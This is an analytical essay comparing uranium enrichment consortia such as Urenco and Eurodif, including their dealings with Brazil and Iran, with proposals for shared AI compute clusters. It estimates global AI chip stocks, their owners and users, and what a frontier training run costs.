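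The Netherlands was also planning to enlarge the Almelo plant and feared that Washington, which opposed the Brazilian deal, might retaliate. In December 1976 the prime minister, Joop den Uyl, wrote to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt proposing to postpone the export until the Dutch had built the new plant. Brazil protested. The Dutch position was partly about weapons and partly about protecting the plant, and the archives Bandarra cites don't show which mattered more.

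Schmidt responded in German papers for the European summit of December 1977, warning that Brazil might buy from the United States or France instead once its commitment to Urenco expired on 31 March 1978. No reactor needed the fuel yet, so Brazil had about three years to find another supplier.

The Dutch government gave way that month. According to the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a secret briefing for senior American officials, it did so because Brazil had refused to change its position and because an American recommendation to supply fuel for Brazil's first reactor, Angra I, had weakened the Dutch case. Under the compromise, Brazil would store its plutonium under IAEA rules if the agency had such rules by 1985, when the first Urenco fuel would be due for reprocessing. Otherwise, Brazil and the three Urenco governments would work out their own arrangement. Brazil agreed in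 January 1978, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard, the parliamentary record.

The Dutch parliament then reopened the question. In early February it approved the enlargement of Almelo but demanded a new safeguards agreement before Urenco delivered anything to Brazil. It also wanted firmer rules on plutonium storage in place by 1981 and wanted any new Urenco customer to accept full-scope safeguards.

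### Could Britain and West Germany have supplied Brazil alone?

The CIA thought the other two Urenco partners would probably try to supply Brazil on their own if the Dutch kept resisting, even if this damaged the consortium. According to the briefing, the Dutch knew this and realised they had little leverage. Some West German businessmen were disappointed that the Dutch parliament had approved the Almelo extension, because a refusal would have given them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, in West Germany.

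This was a forecast by American analysts, and neither the CIA nor Bandarra quotes an explicit threat from London or Bonn. But the CIA made the forecast at the time and had no stake in the Dutch debate. The forecast also fits Bannink's later account, in which threats to end the treaty were used to force decisions.

The two governments had no good legal way to do it. Exports needed a unanimous decision. According to the text published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, so did ending the treaty early. The treaty barred withdrawal for ten years and then required a year's notice, so no state could have left before July 1982, after the first deliveries to Brazil were due. Uranium from Britain's old diffusion plant would have been outside the treaty, but neither Bandarra nor the CIA mentions London considering it.

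Britain and West Germany would also have needed more capacity. Urenco produced about 390 tonnes SWU in 1979, according to Hansard (1980), and until then had supplied only power companies in its three home countries. If each Brazilian reactor needed 120 tonnes a year, as in the earlier 1-gigawatt example, the two reactors would have taken about 60% of that output. The partners would have had to expand the British plant at Capenhurst or build at Gronau in less than four years.

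The Dutch would probably have lost more than their partners from a break. They would have forfeited their share of Urenco's profits and what influence they had over British and German export policy. Their government had recently cited keeping that influence as a reason for meeting its partners' demands. The CIA also believed that Britain and West Germany could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch held back the Almelo extension. The CIA's briefing doesn't give the legal basis, but it may be Article III of the treaty, which requires the joint companies to do their best to meet orders from customers in the three countries, even if they have to build new capacity.

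The Dutch veto was legally solid but politically weak, because if the Netherlands had used it to stop one delivery, it might have lost the right to stop any others.

### What Brazil accepted

On 20 March 1978, a member of Parliament asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether he would veto the export. Benn replied, "There is no need for a veto," and said the safeguards already negotiated were adequate (Hansard, 1978). That was Britain's view, but the Dutch were still trying to get more safeguards. On 11 May, a Foreign Office minister told the House that the "prolonged discussions" with the Dutch, the Germans and the Brazilians were continuing.

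The Dutch lower house eventually approved the deliveries by a narrow majority. The governing parties had 77 seats and two small parties added four, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power. A group of Christian Democrats had criticised the sale for months but voted for it under the threat of a cabinet crisis.

*Levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, reprints the notes on supplying enriched uranium to Brazil that the Dutch ambassador and the Brazilian foreign minister exchanged in Brasília on 1 September 1978. The uranium, and all nuclear material later produced from it, came under the 1976 safeguards agreement, which rules out any explosive use. Brazil could re-export it only with West German consent. All four governments would promote an IAEA storage system for plutonium and,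 if that failed, agree on one among themselves. The Tractatenblad also printed a further exchange from three days later, in which West Germany undertook to get Dutch agreement before consenting to any re-export of uranium enriched in the Netherlands.

The Dutch ambassador also read out an interpretative statement in Brasília. He said his government understood that one of the two storage systems would be ready before Brazil reprocessed any Urenco fuel, and that work on the fallback would begin if the IAEA had no system at least two years before then. He added that he assumed Brazil shared this view. Brazil's formal reply accepted the note and did not refer to the statement.

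| What the Dutch wanted | What they got in September 1978 |
|---|---|
| Brazil joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Safeguards on Urenco's uranium and on material made from it |
| Firm rules on plutonium storage by 1981 | A promise to agree rules later; with reprocessing due in 1985, work on the fallback could wait until 1983 |
| Full-scope safeguards for new customers | Nothing in the notes, which concern only Brazil |
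| A say over re-export | Agreement required, through Bonn, for uranium enriched in the Netherlands |

This was a modest result for about two years of resistance. Brazil had refused special foreign control of its plutonium, but it eventually promised to store plutonium under rules that three European governments would help write. It is unclear how much that promise would have been worth, because the German programme slowed down in the 1980s. Forty-five years after the 1975 agreement, only one of the eight planned reactors, Angra II, had been built.

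Meanwhile, Brazil developed enrichment outside the arrangement, in a secret "parallel" programme that it ran beside the civilian one. The programme's official disclosure revived criticism of the deal in West Germany in 1989, with critics accusing Brazil of misusing German technology to work towards a weapon. Bandarra points out that the parallel programme had its own institutions and budget. Urenco's conditions did not apply to it because they covered only Urenco's uranium and what came from that uranium.

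In March 1994 Brazil came under the full-scope safeguards that the Dutch parliament had wanted, but through an agreement that it and Argentina had signed with the IAEA and their new joint inspection agency. The agreement opened Brazil's enrichment to regular inspections but did not end it, and the Brazilian navy kept working on enrichment, as NEI Magazine reported. Brazil probably found the terms easier to accept together with its neighbour and rival than as a customer at the request of the Dutch.

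### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Iran held 10% of Eurodif through Sofidif, a French-Iranian holding company. It owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. In 1974 the Shah's government also lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today. The American report that Barzashka posted describes a second company, Coredif, formed in 1975 to study and perhaps build another plant of the same type. Iran held 20% of Coredif directly, and Eurodif held 51%. Counting its tenth of Eurodif's share, Iran would have had about a quarter of the second plant.

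The Iranian revolution took place in 1979, the year the plant at Tricastin began production. Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran, and the two sides have blamed each other since.

In the French account, Iran ended the arrangement. According to the law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, Iran defaulted on its payments in 1979 after the new regime decided to drop the previous government's nuclear programme. Eurodif claimed compensation, and Sofidif claimed unpaid accounts. A Paris judge let them freeze up to nine billion francs of the money that the French Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran on the loan. Iranian officials maintain that Eurodif withheld their uranium because the United States put pressure on France, according to the Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, by Richard Nephew, a former American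 deputy envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson.

The evidence favours the French account for 1979. The plant had barely started, so there was little enriched uranium to withhold, and Arms Control Today also reports that Iran cancelled because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. Iran has a stronger case about 1991. By then it had changed its mind and asked for uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was already under Western sanctions at the time, and it was still an indirect shareholder.

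The money was easier to settle than the uranium. France agreed to a first repayment of $330 million at the end of 1986, and the Iranian parliament then approved arbitration over the rest, according to *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*, a report in the energy newsletter MEES. Nephew and Clawson link the decision to repay to the murder of Eurodif's former head, Georges Besse, in November 1986. They say that the murder came a week before the decision and that the killers acknowledged acting for Iran. But the MEES report cites the newsletter's 3 November issue on the agreement, which suggests that the two governments had been close to a deal before the murder. At the end of 1991 Iran received $1.6 billion in all, the loan plus interest, and the French companies received compensation for their losses.

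Iran kept its shares, but they brought it little beyond dividends. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Iran's Position within EURODIF* (2007) stated that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif only sat on Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on its dividends. By 2007 France was withholding even the dividends, because the UN Security Council had frozen the assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

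Iran's stake gave it almost no power over France. The plant was on French soil and under French law, the French held the money Iran had lent, and French courts decided whether to freeze it. In the leverage formula, these facts raised what Iran would lose by leaving, but Iran left anyway in 1979 because its new government placed little value on what membership offered. When Iran wanted enriched uranium again, it had no way to compel delivery.

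Iran then built its own enrichment plants. Its officials cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. The grievance is real but also convenient, since Nephew and Clawson suspect that the same officials want to keep open the option of a weapon. Although Iran was a shareholder in Eurodif, the centrifuge designs it used came from Urenco, stolen by a Pakistani network whose head, A. Q. Khan, supplied them to Iran.

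### Did either consortium restrain its own members?

Urenco clearly restrained a member once. West Germany wanted to sell centrifuges to Brazil, but two of its partners vetoed the sale. West Germany accepted the veto, presumably because it needed Urenco for its own reactor fuel and had another process to offer Brazil. The veto covered only the jointly owned technology, so West Germany still sold Brazil a different enrichment process and the rest of the fuel cycle.

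American influence may also have been behind the veto. Bandarra quotes a Brazilian admiral who told a congressional inquiry in 1990 that Britain and the Netherlands acted "under the inspiration of the United States". He is not the best witness to British and Dutch motives, but the Dutch fear of American retaliation over Almelo makes his claim more plausible.

Other commitments did more to keep the three governments from weapons, or to keep them from helping others get them:

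- West Germany had accepted limits on its nuclear activities in the Paris accords of 1954. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. The United States and the Soviet Union had designed that treaty partly to keep the bomb out of German hands. Bandarra describes Urenco as Bonn's way round the 1954 limits, which would mean that the consortium loosened the constraints on its most closely watched member.
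- Britain already had nuclear weapons. Article VI of the Almelo treaty forbids the joint companies to produce weapons-grade uranium for explosives, but leaves Britain free to do as it likes in its own plants.
- The Netherlands had the strictest policy of the three, and it got that policy from its voters and parliament. The consortium mostly diluted it.

Even the conditions on Brazil came only partly from Urenco. The Dutch treaty series describes the notes of September 1978 as carrying out both the Almelo treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The West German government claimed that its whole deal with Brazil followed the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Any supplier who had accepted those guidelines would have asked for IAEA safeguards on the uranium. Urenco added the plutonium clause and gave the Dutch a say over re-export.

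Eurodif put no comparable limit on France. It left Italy, Belgium and Spain without enrichment technology, because they had agreed to buy from a plant whose workings they couldn't see. It is hard to say whether any of them would otherwise have built its own plant. Eurodif had no need to restrain partners that never wanted a centrifuge plant, and it didn't stop Iran, the only partner that later wanted one, from getting it.

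American pressure was powerful in these years, but it had limits. Under President Gerald Ford, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger shielded the Brazilian deal from criticism, partly because he feared that France would step in if West Germany withdrew. Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, pressed Bonn to cancel the deal or at least postpone it. Schmidt's ministers decided that a signed contract had to be honoured, and the reactor company went on delivering blueprints. The United States had had more success with South Korea, which depended on it for protection and reactor finance. West Germany was also an ally under American protection, but it was a supplier with an industry to defend, and Brazil, France and at times Britain supported its position.

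Scarcity looks like the weakest of these causes. According to the CIA, other suppliers were eager to sell to Brazil without the Dutch conditions. Schmidt used that competition as an argument against the Dutch, and it worked. If Urenco had been the only seller, Brazil might have accepted firm storage rules by 1981, or it might still have preferred to wait for its own nozzle plants.

Where supply really was short, withholding it often encouraged customers to seek their own enrichment. American restrictions on fuel exports helped persuade Brazil to do so in 1974, and the French refusal of 1991 gave Iran its best argument for doing the same. Both governments also had other motives, including prestige and perhaps a weapon, so the refusals are only part of the explanation. Still, these cases suggest that a customer who can't easily buy elsewhere may accept the supplier's terms for only a few years,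 while it works on its own plant.

Judging by these two cases, the consortia bound their customers only narrowly and their members even less. Urenco attached conditions to its uranium, and nothing in Bandarra's history suggests that Brazil broke them, but Urenco had no say over what else Brazil did. A partner could block exports of the joint technology as long as the others valued the partnership more than the sale. The members' wider nuclear policies depended on treaties, alliances and domestic politics.

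### The offer to Iran, 2025–26

Iran is now the hardest test for enrichment consortiums, because it has enriched uranium for years and needs little teaching from a partner. On 31 May 2025 American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional consortium to Tehran. Nephew and Clawson sorted the possible versions into three types. In the first, like Eurodif, Iran would pay for a stake and receive fuel but host no plant. In the second, members would divide the stages of fuel production, so Iran might convert ore into gas and send it abroad for enrichment. In the third, a "black box", Iran would host a plant run by foreigners, as the United States hosts Urenco's plant in New Mexico without access to its centrifuges.

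Iran has an obvious objection to the first type because it has already tried it. The second also leaves enrichment under foreign control, and Iranian officials insist that they need a domestic programme as a backup to the fuel that Russia's Rosatom supplies for the Bushehr power station. The third faces an American objection. Nephew and Clawson argue that any enrichment plant inside Iran is a possible path to a weapon, whoever owns or operates it, because the government could seize it. They advise Washington to judge a joint plant as if Iran might one day take over all its centrifuges.

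Their argument follows from Eurodif. Its plant at Tricastin was in France, and France's partners held only shares and contracts. If the plant were in Iran, Tehran would have the advantage, and the foreign shareholders would have as little power over the plant as Iran had over Tricastin.

Nephew and Clawson also doubt that anyone in the region needs the fuel, because Middle Eastern nuclear programmes either have fuel contracts already or are too undeveloped to need more. Membership would therefore be worth little to Iran as a source of fuel, and under the leverage formula it would give Iran almost no reason to accept strict conditions. Any real inducement would have to come from elsewhere, such as sanctions relief.

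The talks since then have moved in that direction. War broke out on 28 February 2026, and the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but fighting resumed about two weeks later. The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) reports that in September Iran offered to dilute its 60% enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party in return for an end to the attacks and the naval blockade, and the release of frozen assets. At the end of October, Business Today's *Iran may transfer enriched uranium to third country* reported a draft framework with the same two options for the stockpile and sanctions relief in stages. Neither report mentions a jointly owned plant. Iran sent a proposal through Qatar in early November that might include one, but Arab News' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) gives no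 details.

Reports of the American position conflict. On 9 November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed a claim by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67% on Iranian soil. That would be a large concession, because the White House had called domestic enrichment a "red line" in April. Less than two weeks later, Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, also citing Al Arabiya, reported that Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would give up its stockpile and not resume enrichment. Without confirmation, both reports are weak evidence. Iran's position on the stockpile may have hardened too. In November the secretary of its security council ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

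Any joint plant would also need inspectors, who have mostly lost access to Iran's nuclear sites. In a joint statement on 19 November, the United States, France, Germany and Britain said that the IAEA had been unable to keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. Its inspectors had visited only Bushehr since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. On 18 November, Iran, Russia and China said in their own joint statement that full inspections could resume only when the attacks and threats stopped.

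By late November the two sides had not agreed even on how to start. Стандарт's *Пробив*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, quotes the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying there was nothing new to announce. Under his plan, Washington would meet Iran's demands first, and Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz and begin talks on a final settlement. Washington had not confirmed that it accepted the plan.

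## How much frontier-scale compute lies outside any single cluster?

Brazil could resist the Dutch conditions because other countries were willing to sell it uranium. If a member of a shared AI cluster disliked its partners' rules, it would also look for another supplier, and it would have many more to choose from. Its bargaining position would depend on how much compute those suppliers hold and whether they rent it out in lots large enough to train a leading model.

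### The world stock

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. Nearly every public figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the total from sales. Its *AI Chip Sales* combines the revenue that chip designers report with prices and volumes from analysts and the press. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's capacity. Most of the estimates' 90% ranges span a factor of about two.

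Individual estimates can change a lot. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's own figures into account. But a Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.

About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of this compute was running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of the year if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

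The stock has grown quickly since. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's work, says it grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Since roughly 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025, that growth implies about 31 million by mid-2026. Quarterly sales give the same total. Buyers took about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. On that trend, they bought another 5 million and then 6 million in the next two quarters, which also brings the total to about 31 million. Both calculations use Epoch's data, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying estimates. With the same installation lags, all 31 million would be running by some point between late September and late December 2026.

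This is slower than the threefold growth of 2025, and much slower than in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. It is still very fast in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the AI chips it makes for Google.

### What an H100e measures

Epoch's H100e figures are based on peak speed, measured as the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do in a second. ("8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number, and lower precision is faster.) The H100 can do 1,979 trillion, and the seventh generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU, can do about 2.3 times as many.

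An H100e measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. It ignores how much memory the chip has, how quickly data reaches it and how well the software works. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is much less accurate for running models. The Russian report describes a separate Epoch index for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and must keep a lot of text in memory. On that index, world capacity grew 4.6 times in the year when H100e grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's newer GB300 chip has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, although its advantage in peak speed is much smaller. The index is also theoretical, and when Epoch's researchers checked it against a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

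A consortium trying to control where its members *run* models would therefore face a supply of compute outside its cluster that has grown even faster than the H100e figures suggest.

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 newspaper report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch for "about 20 million AI chips" in the world's data centres. This is a count of physical chips, so it is compatible with 31 million H100e if the average chip is about one and a half times as fast as an H100. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's GB200 at about 2.5 H100e.

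None of these totals shows how many of the chips are linked together.

### Owners

The five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from Google's own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, though they can also rent compute abroad, and Elon Musk's xAI owned about 3%. The remaining fifth or so, some 4 million H100e, belonged to neoclouds, governments, universities and other companies.

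On Rothwell's index of market concentration, AI compute scores between about 1,200 and 1,500, compared with about 3,000 for enrichment in 2008 and the old American threshold of 1,800. Google's quarter of the compute contributes about 625 points and Meta's share about 130. The other three hyperscalers hold about 35% between them, which adds at least 400 points and at most about 700, since none is larger than Google. Everyone else adds very little.

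The result is very different for chip designers. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 65% of the total, and that share alone contributes more than 4,200 points. Chip design is therefore more concentrated than enrichment was in any year of Rothwell's table, while ownership of the finished chips is much less concentrated. This supports the earlier point that uranium is a better analogy for chip factories than for data centres.

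As with uranium, shares of capacity don't show how much is for sale. Meta has no cloud business, so its chips were not on the market in 2025. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division, but that half serves the business version of its own Gemini models as well as outside customers. The hyperscalers' share may also have stopped rising. In the quarter ending January 2026 they still provided slightly more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Epoch AI notes that smaller customers led the growth.

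Some AI clusters already have several owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions joint ventures and special-purpose companies through which data-centre developers and outside investors own part of a site. Examples include some of xAI's data centres and Hyperion, a very large data centre that Meta is building. These co-owners are investors, so the sites are a precedent for sharing the cost of a cluster but not for giving governments a veto over its use.

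### Users

Ownership says little about who trains the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90% range | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
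| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | mostly Meta, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the running stock if the stock was 16 million, but about half if it was only 12 million. Epoch's statement that the five probably used less than half of the total therefore depends partly on how quickly data centres install their chips. Smaller AI companies used some of the rest, as did biology research, the many firms that run freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos.

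The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending of $16.3 billion, is close to this figure at 1.64 million H100e. But the two methods' estimates for the end of 2024 differed more, at 384,000 and 506,000. The Anthropic figure is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between AI research and the rest of its business.

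OpenAI and Anthropic rented virtually all of their compute from cloud partners. Together they rented nearly 3 million H100e, about ten times the size of a 300,000-chip cluster. Both companies grew while renting. Anthropic, for example, went from about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 1.19 million a year later. Both also added suppliers in 2026, OpenAI with Amazon and Anthropic with CoreWeave and SpaceX. They are reportedly interested in owning more hardware. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has arranged for the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, which would be about ten times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

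A shared cluster of 300,000 H100e would give its members, between them, about half the compute that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, was using at the end of 2025. A cluster of a million H100e would match Meta's laboratory. This limits V_i, the value of membership in the leverage formula, even before outside options are counted. Governments without a large cluster might still value their share highly, but a leading AI company would probably treat it as a supplement to the compute it already rents.

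### Anthropic rents a rival's data centre

In May 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX. SpaceX had acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes directly with Anthropic.

Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's list of sites, it was the largest AI data centre in the world from September 2024, when it had 100,000 H100e, until June 2025, when an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it. The largest data centre of early 2025 was entirely available to a competitor about a year later. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, a larger site SpaceX was building nearby, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the two together. It had reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

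Epoch thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium, which would suggest that it wanted the capacity badly. If the whole $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly $1.50 to $2.50. The true price of the new deal is below $5.70 because it also includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch does not say how much. The deal would have to cover about 685,000 H100e in total to bring the price down to $2.50.

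The deal shows that an entire frontier-sized data centre can change users by contract, even between rivals. Anthropic did not need to wait for anyone to build it. If a consortium that owned a shared cluster had vetoed one of Anthropic's training runs in the spring of 2026, Anthropic could have run it elsewhere.

One deal can't show how often this would work. SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it also had Colossus 2, which had about 560,000 H100e by April 2026. The tenant was one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, and it was renting in a tight market, where the rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. But SpaceX seems to have made a business of renting out compute, since it has also rented capacity to Google, according to Epoch's September report.

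### What one training run needs

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers publish little about their newer models, so later runs may well have been larger. The number of chip-hours that a run takes is its total computation divided by what one chip does in an hour:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

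An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit speed. Utilisation is the share of this peak that a run achieves. Runs fall short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 35% used here is an assumption.

5×10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 4×10⁸

At 35% utilisation, the run therefore needs about 400 million chip-hours, or about 55 days on 300,000 H100s. It would take 39 days at 50% utilisation and 77 days at 25%. Training at 8-bit precision, as some leading laboratories are thought to do, would take about 28 days at 35% utilisation. Within these ranges, a cluster the size of Colossus 1 can train a model of Grok 4's size in one to three months.

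At $1.95 per H100e-hour, the 400 million chip-hours cost about $780 million. They would cost about $1 billion with the 30% price rise of 2026, and $2.3 billion at the ceiling price for Colossus 1. Building a comparable 300,000-chip cluster would cost about $15 billion, or $50,000 per H100e, based on Epoch's estimate that Amazon's New Carlisle site had a capital cost of $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100e.

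A co-owner whose partners vetoed a run of this size could thus run it elsewhere for 5% to 15% of what the shared cluster cost to build. It would need a provider willing to rent out 300,000 linked chips for two months, though, which is not a standard product. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long-term contracts.

The final run is also only part of the work of making a model. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and in 2025 about half of its total compute went to research and training together. A company that rented chips only for the final run would still have to do its experiments somewhere. If the consortium's rules applied only to very large runs, the company could do its experiments on the shared cluster, which would make evading the rules cheaper.

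### How large would the shared cluster be by comparison?

A 300,000-chip cluster would have made up about 2% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and a million-chip cluster about 6%. The same clusters would have made up about 1% and 3% of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026.

Even a million-chip cluster would thus start with 6% of AI compute, slightly less than the 7% of enrichment capacity that Urenco had in 1995, when its customers could easily buy elsewhere. Its share would also shrink much faster. Enrichment plants run for decades in a slowly growing market, whereas the stock of AI compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, so an unchanged cluster would fall to 2.4% within a year. To stay at 6%, the members would have to add another 1.6 million H100e in that year, and more in every following year.

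More sites would be comparable in size to the cluster than its 2% or 6% share of the total might suggest. At the end of May 2026, seven sites on Epoch's list had at least 300,000 H100e each. Microsoft owned two of them, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX owned one each. Epoch's list covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, so seven is a minimum.

### Neoclouds and national projects

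Rental companies outside the hyperscalers have sites approaching the same size. The table shows some of these sites from Epoch's list and several national and public systems from State of AI's *Compute Index*, an inventory of known AI chip clusters. The last column applies the arithmetic above to each site, assuming the whole site is used for nothing else. Epoch made its list in about June 2026, so the entry for the United Arab Emirates is a forecast.

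| Site | Owner | Size in H100e | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | 130,000 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | 110,000 (May 2026) | 5 months |
| Marble, North Carolina | CoreWeave | 79,000 (May 2026) | 7 months |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 (April 2026) | 17 months |
| Stargate UAE | G42, an Emirati AI company | 250,000 (forecast for December 2026) | 2 months |
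| Shakti Cloud, India | Yotta | 8,192 (November 2025) | 5.5 years |
| Jean Zay, France | public research centre | 1,456 | 31 years |
| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore | public research centre | 320 | over 140 years |

The neoclouds add less independent supply than the table suggests. Microsoft uses Nscale's site in Portugal and will use CoreWeave's Helios site, which was due to reach 160,000 H100e at the end of June 2026. Microsoft also rents some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds to its own customers. Anthropic and G42 use Lake Mariner. A buyer who asked Microsoft, Nscale and CoreWeave for chips might therefore be asking about some of the same hardware twice. No public source gives a reliable total for the neoclouds, and the fifth of the world stock that belongs to smaller owners is only an upper limit on that total.

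Most of the public systems are research machines for universities and national scientists. Sweden's new system, which entered production in June 2026, has 1,528 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, and an Italian upgrade has 1,328 H100s. None of these could train a model of Grok 4's size in any useful time, but some could train older frontier models. GPT-4's training run comes to 16 million chip-hours under the same assumptions, which would take Yotta's 8,192 H100s under three months and Jean Zay about fifteen. So a government with a modest national system could now train a model on the scale of the best of 2023 without anyone else's permission, provided it had the researchers and the data.

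Stargate UAE is far larger. Epoch expects it to reach 2 million H100e by the start of 2028, which would make it one of the largest sites in the world. But Epoch lists OpenAI as its user, so the Emirati owner may not be free to use much of it for its own models.

### A run ten times larger

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. On that trend, a training run of 5×10²⁷ FLOP would come about 17 months after Grok 4, around the end of 2026. It would need about 4 billion chip-hours.

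| | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 5×10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Time on 300,000 H100s | 55 days | 18 months |
| Time on 1 million H100s | 17 days | 5.5 months |
| H100s needed to finish in 55 days | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Share of 16 million H100e | 2% | 19% |
| Share of 31 million H100e | 1% | 10% |
| Rent at $1.95 an hour | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |

Compute is still fairly abundant by global standards, since nine-tenths of the world's mid-2026 stock would be left over. But $7.7 billion is more than Anthropic's entire 2025 cloud bill. A run on 300,000 chips would probably take too long to be useful, because competitors would release better models before it finished.

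Far fewer chips are linked at any one site than exist in total. No site on Epoch's list had a million H100e at the end of May 2026. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to pass a million in July, Meta's Prometheus site to reach it in October, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to reach it in November. Epoch forecasts eight sites of a million or more at the start of 2028. Two of them, Meta's Hyperion and a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have at least 3.5 million H100e and could do the larger run in under two months. These forecasts depend on construction schedules, which often slip. Improvements in distributed training would make the size of any one site matter less.

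The size of the largest runs has grown about fivefold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the largest single data centre and 2.6-fold for the world's stock of compute. If these rates continued, the share of the world's compute that a 55-day frontier run occupies would nearly double every year. Demand from the leading developers could also use up spare compute. In a deliberately simple scenario from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world stock triples. They would be using about 80% within five years, or in little more than three if the world stock grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did over the past year. Epoch doubts that the companies could keep this up, because total spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

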